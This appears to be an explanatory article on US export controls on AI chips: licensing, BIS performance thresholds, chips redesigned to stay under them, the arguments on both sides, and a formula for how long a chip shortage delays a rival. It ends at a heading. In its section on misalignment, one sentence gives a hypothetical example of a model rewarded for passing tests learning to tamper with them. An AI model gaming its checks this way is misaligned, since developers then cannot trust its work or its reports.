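# US export controls on AI chips: preventing misuse or speeding up a race

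## What an AI chip export control is, and what people fear from AI

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to certain countries and customers. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022, mainly against China, and has rewritten them several times since. Supporters say they help keep dangerous AI from people who would use it to do harm, whether a hostile army or a small group that wants a biological weapon. Critics blame the controls for a race in which Chinese leaders conclude that they must catch up whatever it takes, American developers hurry to stay ahead, and both sides cut corners on safety. Both could be right, because the controls could keep chips from people who would misuse them and also speed up a race.

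### Why chips became the point of control

An AI model learns through an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. Its developer first trains it, which sets the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and then runs it for users. Both stages take computing power, or compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, would need about 320 years to perform that many operations at its theoretical top speed. Ten thousand H100s would need about twelve days, and in practice a good deal longer, since chips rarely work at top speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over thirteen years.

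Chips are easier to police than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical goods that somebody has to build, ship and plug in. Data and finished models are hard to police because they can be copied as computer files, and research ideas spread through published papers. Ansari, who works on computing at the University of Chester, bases the case for governing AI through compute on three properties. Governments can detect compute, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. They can also exclude people from it by restricting who buys the chips, and they can count how much of it there is.

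The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. As of 2023, only Samsung and Intel also made the most advanced processors. To print the finest circuit patterns, these manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments can therefore restrict nearly all of the world's supply, as long as they agree to do so.

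All this assumes that whoever lacks chips will also lack capable AI. Ansari collects several reasons to doubt that. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines scattered across continents rather than in one big data centre. Mueller, a sceptic whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. But 10 billion parameters is small beside the leading models, so the evidence from scattered training casts more doubt on whether controls can limit older capabilities than on whether they can limit future ones.

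### How a control works, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. This entry defines the chips by their performance, regardless of who makes them, and covers graphics processors, tensor processors and any other chip that does the same work.

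A listed item requires a licence only when the regulations name its destination, user or use.

The simplest of these triggers is the chip's destination. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence for three groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS keeps group D:1 for national security reasons and D:4 for missile technology, while D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported chip moves on to a buyer who isn't allowed to have it. The same rule removed a worldwide licence requirement that had remained in the regulations until then from an earlier policy, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On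 Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Whether an export is restricted can depend as much on the user as on the destination. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes rules that treat a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China as a restricted buyer, even when the chips go to its office in another country. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom nobody may send specified US goods without a licence. The Chinese technology group Huawei has been on it since 2019. Some uses also require a licence, including certain supercomputers and, since November 2026, data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

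To apply for a licence to export AI chips, the exporter must attach a purchase order, which may be conditional on the licence, and state the total processing power of the shipment, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations. BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on the order. It reviews the application with other government agencies, and the outcome depends heavily on the standard they apply. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse, and in a case-by-case review they judge each application on its facts.

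The government can open or close a market by changing the standard for reviewing license applications, without changing the list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The applicant had to certify, among other things, that the sale would not delay orders from American customers and that the buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, so a Chinese company was more likely to get a license for an H200 in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

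US export controls also apply to some goods made abroad. An Nvidia chip may go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends the regulations to certain foreign-made goods if they were made using US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of US technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software or machines, so the rule can also cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC. Separately, the regulations cover foreign goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled US parts.

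A factory that wants to export an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a controlled data-centre chip. It can rebut this presumption in a few ways, such as by providing a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer or showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

BIS cannot tell from any of these steps where a chip is a year after the sale. Ansari points out that the controls depend on the ability to check the end user, notice diversion through third countries and block access through rented machines, but do not provide any of these abilities.

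### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needed a number that would separate an AI chip from an ordinary one, and it chose total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. In practice, people multiply the operations per second listed on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions, by the bit length.

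Using the speed advertised on a datasheet can lead a reader to miscalculate a chip's TPP. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk because the chip reaches that speed only with sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero in models that engineers have thinned out in a fixed pattern. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which NVIDIA (2024) put at half the advertised figure, or about 989.5 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest part of the entry.

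TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, which keeps a designer from lowering it by quoting a different number format. The H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is the same in both formats. At 64 bits it does only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 4,300, but BIS uses the highest value across formats.

TPP does not measure memory, which is where the H100 and the H200 differ. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the think tank IFP, calls the H200 essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100. The two have the same processor and the same TPP, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from it, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8 terabytes a second. The difference matters most when a model is running, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from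 memory to write each fragment of an answer, and this often slows it down. According to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the benefit is greatest in work with very long texts, where the H100 runs out of memory first. NVIDIA claims that the H200 runs language models up to twice as fast as the H100. That is a vendor's best case, but TPP would not reflect even a much smaller gain. The January 2026 policy for China therefore limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

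### Four dangers that pull against each other

Misuse means using AI to cause harm on purpose. Discussions of AI safety tend to focus on criminals who get help with a cyberattack or terrorists who get help with a pathogen, but the export controls were first aimed at misuse by states. The consulting firm KPMG's summary of the October 2022 rules listed better military decision-making, weapons design and surveillance, including surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities, among the uses at issue. A measure that works against a state with a large budget and a national laboratory may do little against a few people with a laptop, and vice versa.

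Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and the model may not learn what they meant. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. An export control can keep a Chinese company from training a misaligned system, but it does not stop an American company from training one. Any effect on misalignment as a whole must therefore come indirectly, through how fast and how carefully developers work.

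In an AI race, rivals develop AI faster and with less care because each fears that the other will get there first. This fear matters more than the actual gap between them, so two developers far apart may race if each believes the other is close. American officials have at times described the purpose of the controls in competitive terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, opened its January 2026 policy with the need to maintain the country's "technological superiority".

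The last fear is concentration of power, in which so few states, firms or people control advanced AI that others cannot check them. Ansari reports that some researchers worry about the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert", countries with little or none of the world's AI computing power and therefore little say in how AI is built or governed.

Reducing one of these dangers can easily worsen another. Withholding chips may keep a rival's army from using AI, but it also gives the rival a reason to build its own chip industry. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire in this way, while very lax ones let evasion persist. The model shows that this mechanism is coherent, but it doesn't establish whether the real controls are too strict or too lax. A remote off-switch inside every exported chip would make smuggling less attractive, but it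 would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. Publishing an AI model's parameters for anyone to download spreads power more widely, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help with weapons.

The hardest case to judge is a lead, the distance in time or capability between one developer or country and the next. A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to test a system it is worried about and still be ahead, but it can also use those two years to go faster. A lead long enough to allow such a pause also concentrates power in the developer or country that holds it.

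### Who is arguing

China hawks in Congress, the security agencies and Washington's think tanks see China as the main military and economic rival of the United States. They want strict controls with few exceptions, and for most of them the goal is a larger American lead.

Chip firms lose sales under the controls. Nvidia, which has the most to lose, argues that a ban gives Huawei the Chinese market and leads Chinese developers to learn to work without American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial motive, but that does not make the argument wrong, and the government has at times made a version of it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

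AI laboratories buy chips and compete with Chinese developers, so restrictions on China tend to benefit them commercially. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly asked for tighter restrictions. Allied governments are in a more awkward position. The controls would have gaps without the cooperation of companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and those companies give up Chinese customers for a policy that the US largely sets. China's government condemns the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development and has invested heavily in making its own chips.

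AI safety researchers disagree about the controls. Some favour them because they expect a lead to allow more time for caution, or because fewer well-equipped developers would make a later agreement easier to reach. Others expect the controls to destroy the trust that such an agreement would need. Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, describes the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes an international agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he and his colleagues Heim and Anderljung have also warned that centralised control of compute could entrench the power of those who already have it.

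## The controls of 2022 to 2024 and the chips designed around them

Until the autumn of 2022, an American company could sell a data-centre chip to almost anyone in China, apart from organisations on the Entity List and customers it knew to be working for the military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then restricted sales to the whole country in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the rules that Belfield likens to a non-proliferation regime. BIS said that exporters could no longer easily tell where their goods would end up because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry.

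### October 2022: a line drawn at the A100

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second in total. BIS calculated the score in much the same way as today's TPP. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, scores 4,992 and has links that carry 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS had in effect fitted the thresholds to this one product. It reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

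BIS included link speed because a leading model is too large to train on one chip. Developers split the work across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle. The test also exempted fast chips that worked mostly alone, such as those in gaming computers.

But a chip that fell below either of the rule's two thresholds was still legal to export. About a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power, which was more than three times the threshold for processing power. The slower links were a disadvantage for Chinese buyers, but they only connect chips inside one server, and engineers can divide up a model so that less data has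 to cross them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later trained a leading model on H800s.

The 2022 rule also required a licence for chips and computer parts going into any Chinese supercomputer that could do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a large hall. About 1,500 H100s would reach that threshold on paper. BIS also extended its authority over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The list had left a gap, since many parts based on American technology are made outside the United States. One of the 28, the National University of Defense Technology, had used American processors in two supercomputers that BIS believed were helping with nuclear weapons work.

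The last part was meant to keep China from making its own substitutes. BIS required licences for certain chipmaking machines, and for any American item going to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything newer. BIS set separate limits for memory chips. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, even if the goods they were shipping or servicing had no American content. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the US or friendly countries.

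### October 2023: performance density and the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the controls with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the new BIS rule of 17 October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed link speed from the definition of a restricted chip. (BIS wrote in one reply to a public comment that it was keeping the link-speed test, but the new definition has no such test.) A high TPP alone was now enough to restrict a chip. For chips with a lower TPP, BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres.

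BIS added density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If a designer cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is under 4,800, and a buyer could order four times as many. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the die area, so its density would be the same as the H100's. To lower the density, the designer has to spread the same processing power over more silicon, which makes the chip expensive for its performance.

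The strictest tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A 4,800-TPP chip on one of the largest dies a factory can print has roughly that density. A second tier covers weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send second-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days.

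The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, and the other three chips share a die design that measures 814.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Licence for China under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
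| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No, links under 600 | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No, TPP under 4,800 | No, under both tiers |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, under the 2,400 that would have put it in the second tier, and its performance density is just below the alternative limit of 3.2. Nvidia stayed under these limits by using the H100's large die with only about 15% of its processing power available. Because the rule no longer counted link speed, Nvidia restored the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second.

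The thresholds also affected gaming chips. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centres from the density test but still applied the TPP limit of 4,800 to them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Neither TPP nor density measures memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of it to the H100's 80, which it reads at 4 terabytes a second rather than 3.35. The H20 is a poor chip for training models but a good one for running them. If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes for each fragment of an answer. The H100 can do this at most 48 times a second, and the H20 at most 57. For a single user, the H20, which was legal to sell, could therefore be faster than the banned H100. The advantage shrinks when a data centre serves many users at once,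 because the chip can then read the parameters once for a whole batch of answers, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The H20 is also slow at processing a long question before it starts to answer. Even so, it was good enough at running models that the US government blocked its sale in April 2025, then reversed the decision a few months later.

BIS could have seen this coming, but it had set the thresholds with training in mind. It wrote in the 2023 rule that their purpose was to make sure that chips "for AI training are controlled". Training got most of the attention in 2023, and a country that cannot train good models has fewer of them to run. The case for focusing on training looks weaker now that developers release capable models for anyone to download.

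BIS also targeted Chinese chip designers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it added two companies and their affiliates, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List alongside the 2023 rules. The companies, Biren and Moore Threads, design processors that compete with Nvidia's, and the listing cut them off from advanced chip factories abroad.

### Why the Gulf states needed licences too

The 2022 chip restrictions covered only China at first, so a Chinese company could avoid them by buying chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. It also wanted to close routes through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI.

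The 2023 rule therefore required a licence for all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also appear on either of two lists of friendly states. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are in D:4, the missile technology group. Israel is too, but it stayed exempt because it is also on a friendly list. BIS reviewed applications for countries outside D:5, including the Gulf states, under a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. The licence mainly let BIS examine the buyer before the chips left, but it also gave Washington the leverage it later used in the Gulf chip deals.

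These groups fit the problem only roughly because BIS had drawn them up for other purposes. Singapore and Malaysia, both large data-centre hubs, were in none of them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for restricted chips, but a local company that might resell them did not.

The 2023 rule also left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad. One commenter had warned that China could send its computing work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas.

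### December 2024: memory for China's own chips

By 2024 the main question was what Huawei could make in China, rather than what Nvidia could sell there. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nearly all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A Chinese company that made a good processor still had to buy this memory from one of these three suppliers, and was able to do so until December 2024.

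On 2 December 2024 BIS closed that gap by restricting memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area. Every stack then in production exceeded that limit. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software for making or designing chips, and it added 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. Two new foreign direct product rules extended its authority over equipment made abroad.

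The memory control covered HBM sold separately, but not stacks already packaged with a processor, such as those in the H20. A Chinese company could therefore still buy 96 gigabytes of HBM in an Nvidia H20, but could not buy the same memory to put beside a Huawei processor. This makes much more sense if the goal was to hold back China's chip industry than if it was to keep computing power from China's army.

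### What the controls were officially for

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2022 rule, it named three uses that it wanted to prevent. The first was developing weapons of mass destruction, because supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. The supercomputer controls fit this aim better than the other two. Nuclear simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic, so BIS used it to define a supercomputer, whereas AI models train and run on much shorter numbers.

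The second aim was to slow China's military modernisation. BIS listed military uses of AI such as faster and more accurate decisions, planning, logistics, electronic warfare and autonomous systems. By 2023 it was also describing AI models themselves as a danger, including "large dual-use AI foundation models" that could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The third aim was to limit surveillance, and BIS cited the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Military use and surveillance both depend heavily on running trained models. A police force that scans faces, for example, needs a trained model and chips to run it on, and the H20 is a good chip for running models. A threshold built around training could therefore do little to prevent such uses.

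Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had added a fourth aim three weeks before the first rule. In a speech on 16 September 2022, he rejected the old "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He was talking about a lead in chips, which is not quite the same as a lead in AI. He also praised the controls on Russia for showing that export restrictions could hurt adversaries and even weaken their forces over time.

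The 2022 rule does not list a technological lead among its purposes, but in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that Sullivan's remarks had previewed the controls and said the controls were consistent with his policy. The thresholds also fit that policy. BIS kept the TPP limit at 4,800 while the TPP of Nvidia's best chips rose from about 5,000 in 2020 to about 36,000 in 2024, so the gap between the chips China could buy and those American companies could buy grew with every new generation.

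These aims need different tests of success. If the aim is to limit China's army, the controls work as long as the army lacks the chips it needs, even if Chinese civilian companies do well. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a Chinese company that makes a harmless chatbot is also a problem. BIS insisted that the controls were "not implemented as protective trade measures" and that they left civilian trade alone as far as possible, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's speech.

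Misuse by terrorists, criminals or other private groups is almost absent from these statements. The rules do list chips under "anti-terrorism" controls, but these apply to exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS came closest to addressing such misuse when it agreed with a member of the public who had written that unmonitored AI and supercomputers "may fall into the wrong hands" and threaten the world. Any protection from the controls against a small group with a biological weapon is therefore a side effect of a policy aimed at a state.

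### The objections, and how Washington settled the fight

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's alert *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) predicted that the 2022 rule would damage China's chip and supercomputer industries and disrupt the companies that sold to them, adding that this "was clearly the point of the new rule".

Businesses and others sent BIS 43 comments, which it summarised without naming the writers. Some argued that sales to China pay for American research and that foreign companies would start designing products without American technology. Others warned that Chinese suppliers would take the lost sales, and one reported that China's makers of chip materials had already benefited significantly. BIS conceded that this could happen, but said it had chosen items that China needed and could not make for itself. That defence holds only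 while China can't make them.

A commenter also challenged the military case for the controls, citing research that China's military mostly uses older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. BIS agreed that some Chinese weapons may not need the best chips but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. That answer supports the supercomputer controls better than it supports limiting AI chips for all of Chinese industry.

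Another commenter expected the controls to put growing pressure on China to stay at the frontier of AI and explore every viable way of doing so. BIS acknowledged the comment without disputing it.

Beijing called the controls an abuse of trade rules meant to protect American technological dominance and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it began to use its own position in the supply chain by requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their export to the United States the day after the December 2024 rule. Chinese state media also took up Sullivan's speech, and an opinion column for the state broadcaster CGTN tied American strategy to an "ideological Cold War mentality" (Lamb, 2022).

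None of this changed the direction of policy, partly because critics had few ways to block it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and consult before a rule takes effect, so BIS issued the rules first and took comments afterwards. It said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The comments led to some changes, such as a clearer formula for processing power and narrower limits on what Americans abroad may do, but they did not restore access to the Chinese market.

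Nvidia could not expect much help from Congress either, because both parties broadly supported the controls. One member who passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad still endorsed its security goals. In January 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China jointly asked the new Trump administration to consider restricting the H20. Nvidia's practical option was to keep redesigning its chips.

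The objection Washington took most seriously was that it had acted alone. American toolmakers lost Chinese sales in October 2022, while their Japanese and Dutch rivals could keep selling. BIS had promised to replace its controls with multilateral ones if an international export control group adopted them, but the main such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. The United States instead negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands and reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began restricting 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, one step below the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML had never been able to ship to China. In return for such controls, BIS exempted both countries' equipment exports from one of its new foreign direct product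 rules in December 2024. South Korea, which had no comparable controls, got no exemption.

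## How withholding chips could limit misuse, and where that fails

The argument that chip controls limit misuse has four steps. A country or group gets fewer chips, so it trains weaker models, or trains them later. It therefore gains dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software or designing a pathogen, later or never, and so does less harm. Which step is weakest depends on who would misuse the models.

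A hostile state that wants its own leading models needs tens of thousands of chips or more to train them, so a chip ban can hinder it at the training stage. A criminal or terrorist only needs to use a leading model that someone else has trained, so controls affect him indirectly at best, by delaying when a suitable model becomes available. BIS wrote the controls with states in mind, but some supporters have since extended the argument to terrorists.

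### The supporters' case

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, urged him to keep and tighten the controls. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected that by 2027 AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and able to do months of work on tasks such as designing new weapons, and they did not want China to have such AI first. As evidence that the controls were working, they reported that the head of a leading Chinese AI firm had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. His remark comes from an interested party and doesn't measure how much the controls slowed anyone down.

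Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not. He wrote that more training compute still gives better models when methods get cheaper, because developers spend the savings on training something smarter. DeepSeek's costs were about what would be expected from the normal fall in prices for a model that matched American ones seven to ten months older. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion.

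Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. If China got millions of chips, it could devote a larger share of its talent and capital to military uses than America would. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead at least for a while, and perhaps permanently, because AI can help build better AI. His essay covers only the threat from a rival state, not from criminals or terrorists.

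*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using chip controls against terrorists as well. It would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Licences would identify each chip and its buyer, and inspectors would check that the chip had not been moved. Governments have long kept fissile material from terrorists in this way, and the paper argues that compute determines what an AI can do much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. But developers also improved their methods and data as they added compute, so the correlation cannot show how much compute contributed by itself.

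A bigger problem with the uranium comparison is that every new bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a finished model can be copied for almost nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore also proposes protecting the model's parameters and the research behind it, and screening the people who use the model. The paper expresses the hope that China would guard its own chips, for the same reason that Washington wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's help would make it easier to keep chips from terrorists, but Amodei wants to keep China itself short of chips.

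Anthropic has kept pressing for controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that of the factors America controls, chips and chipmaking tools were the most important that could let China close the gap. Chhabra also conceded that controls on physical chips were "necessary but insufficient", because Chinese companies could rent computing power or use American models online. Amodei has since likened selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, called this "insane hyperbole" and argued that such sales were bad for Anthropic rather than for the country. Anthropic's claims, like Nvidia's, need to be checked against outside evidence.

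### What happens as training gets cheaper

Any shortage of chips matters less as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on compute:

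p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function, f_h, gives the number of operations that the money buys, which depends on the price and quality of chips. The outer function, f_a, gives the performance a developer gets from those operations, which depends on its methods. Both improve every year, so a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it (the access effect). A given sum of money also buys better performance, which helps the richest developers too (the performance effect).

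Suppose a model must reach a certain performance before it can help a novice make a pathogen. At first nobody can train such a model. Then the developer with the most compute can, later a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, though by then the leading developer has a much better model. A chip control lowers the computing power its target gets per dollar (f_h), because the target has to use worse chips or pay smugglers. This delays the spread of access within the target country (the access effect) but does not stop it.

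Who leads matters because the leader is likely to find a dangerous capability first and can prepare before others have it. In cybersecurity, a developer can use its better model to find and fix flaws before others find them with weaker models. Defense is harder in biology, where Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

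Some dangerous tools take very little compute to train. Tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help people develop bioweapons, and one estimate puts AlphaFold's training at about 10^20 operations. A single H100 could do that many operations in about 28 hours at its theoretical top speed, so no plausible chip control would prevent someone from training such a tool.

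### How long the delay lasts

A rough formula shows how much time a shortage of chips might gain. Suppose the leader trains a model today with C operations, and a rival can manage only C/k. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result g-fold each year, then after t years the same model takes C/g^t operations. The rival can train it once g^t = k, which gives:

t = ln k / ln g

The value of g is uncertain. Amodei reported that his team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms gave a 1.68-fold gain a year, and he guessed that this had risen to about 4-fold by January 2025. Pilz and colleagues cite research on image recognition that found the compute needed halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. These numbers suggest a range of perhaps 2.5 to 4, though the top is one executive's guess and the bottom comes from a different kind of AI. The table also includes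 a faster case, g = 6.

| Shortage of compute (k) | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, going from a 10-fold shortage (second row) to a 100-fold shortage (third row) only doubles the delay. That would take a far stricter policy and, at g = 4, add less than two years.

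A chip ban slows a developer in a way that a small budget alone does not, because it cuts off access to better chips. Chip performance per dollar has roughly doubled every two years, or grown 1.4-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget that can buy any chip benefits from both better chips and better methods, so on the older figures its g is about 3.6 and it waits 1.8 years. A developer in a country that cannot buy newer chips benefits only from better methods, and its wait rises to 2.5 years.

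The formula gives the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position, but the leader will have moved on by then. That matters for military competition but less for bioweapons, where the danger starts once a model is good enough, whoever is ahead. The formula also holds the rival's compute constant. If the rival doubles its compute every year, a tenfold shortage sets it back 1.1 years at g = 4 rather than 1.7. The delay could be longer if the rival doesn't get all the new methods, which is possible because leading American developers now publish much less about how they train their models.

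Real gaps have sometimes been much shorter than the formula predicts. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability and estimates the training compute of some models. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released in May 2025, scored about the same on this index as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out three months earlier and used an estimated eight times as much training compute. At g = 4, the formula gives a delay of a year and a half. For efficiency alone to explain a three-month gap, g would have to be in the thousands. DeepSeek may have used better methods than Anthropic, it may have learned from American models' answers, or the tests may not measure some abilities that Claude had. We can't tell which from one pair of models, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast.

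How much a delay is worth depends partly on how soon one expects AI to bring major changes. According to a December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, people who favour strict controls often expect astonishing breakthroughs soon, while some of those who favour selling American technology widely expect the changes to take decades. An 18-month delay could be decisive if breakthroughs are close, but would hardly matter if the changes take decades.

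### Models that anyone can download

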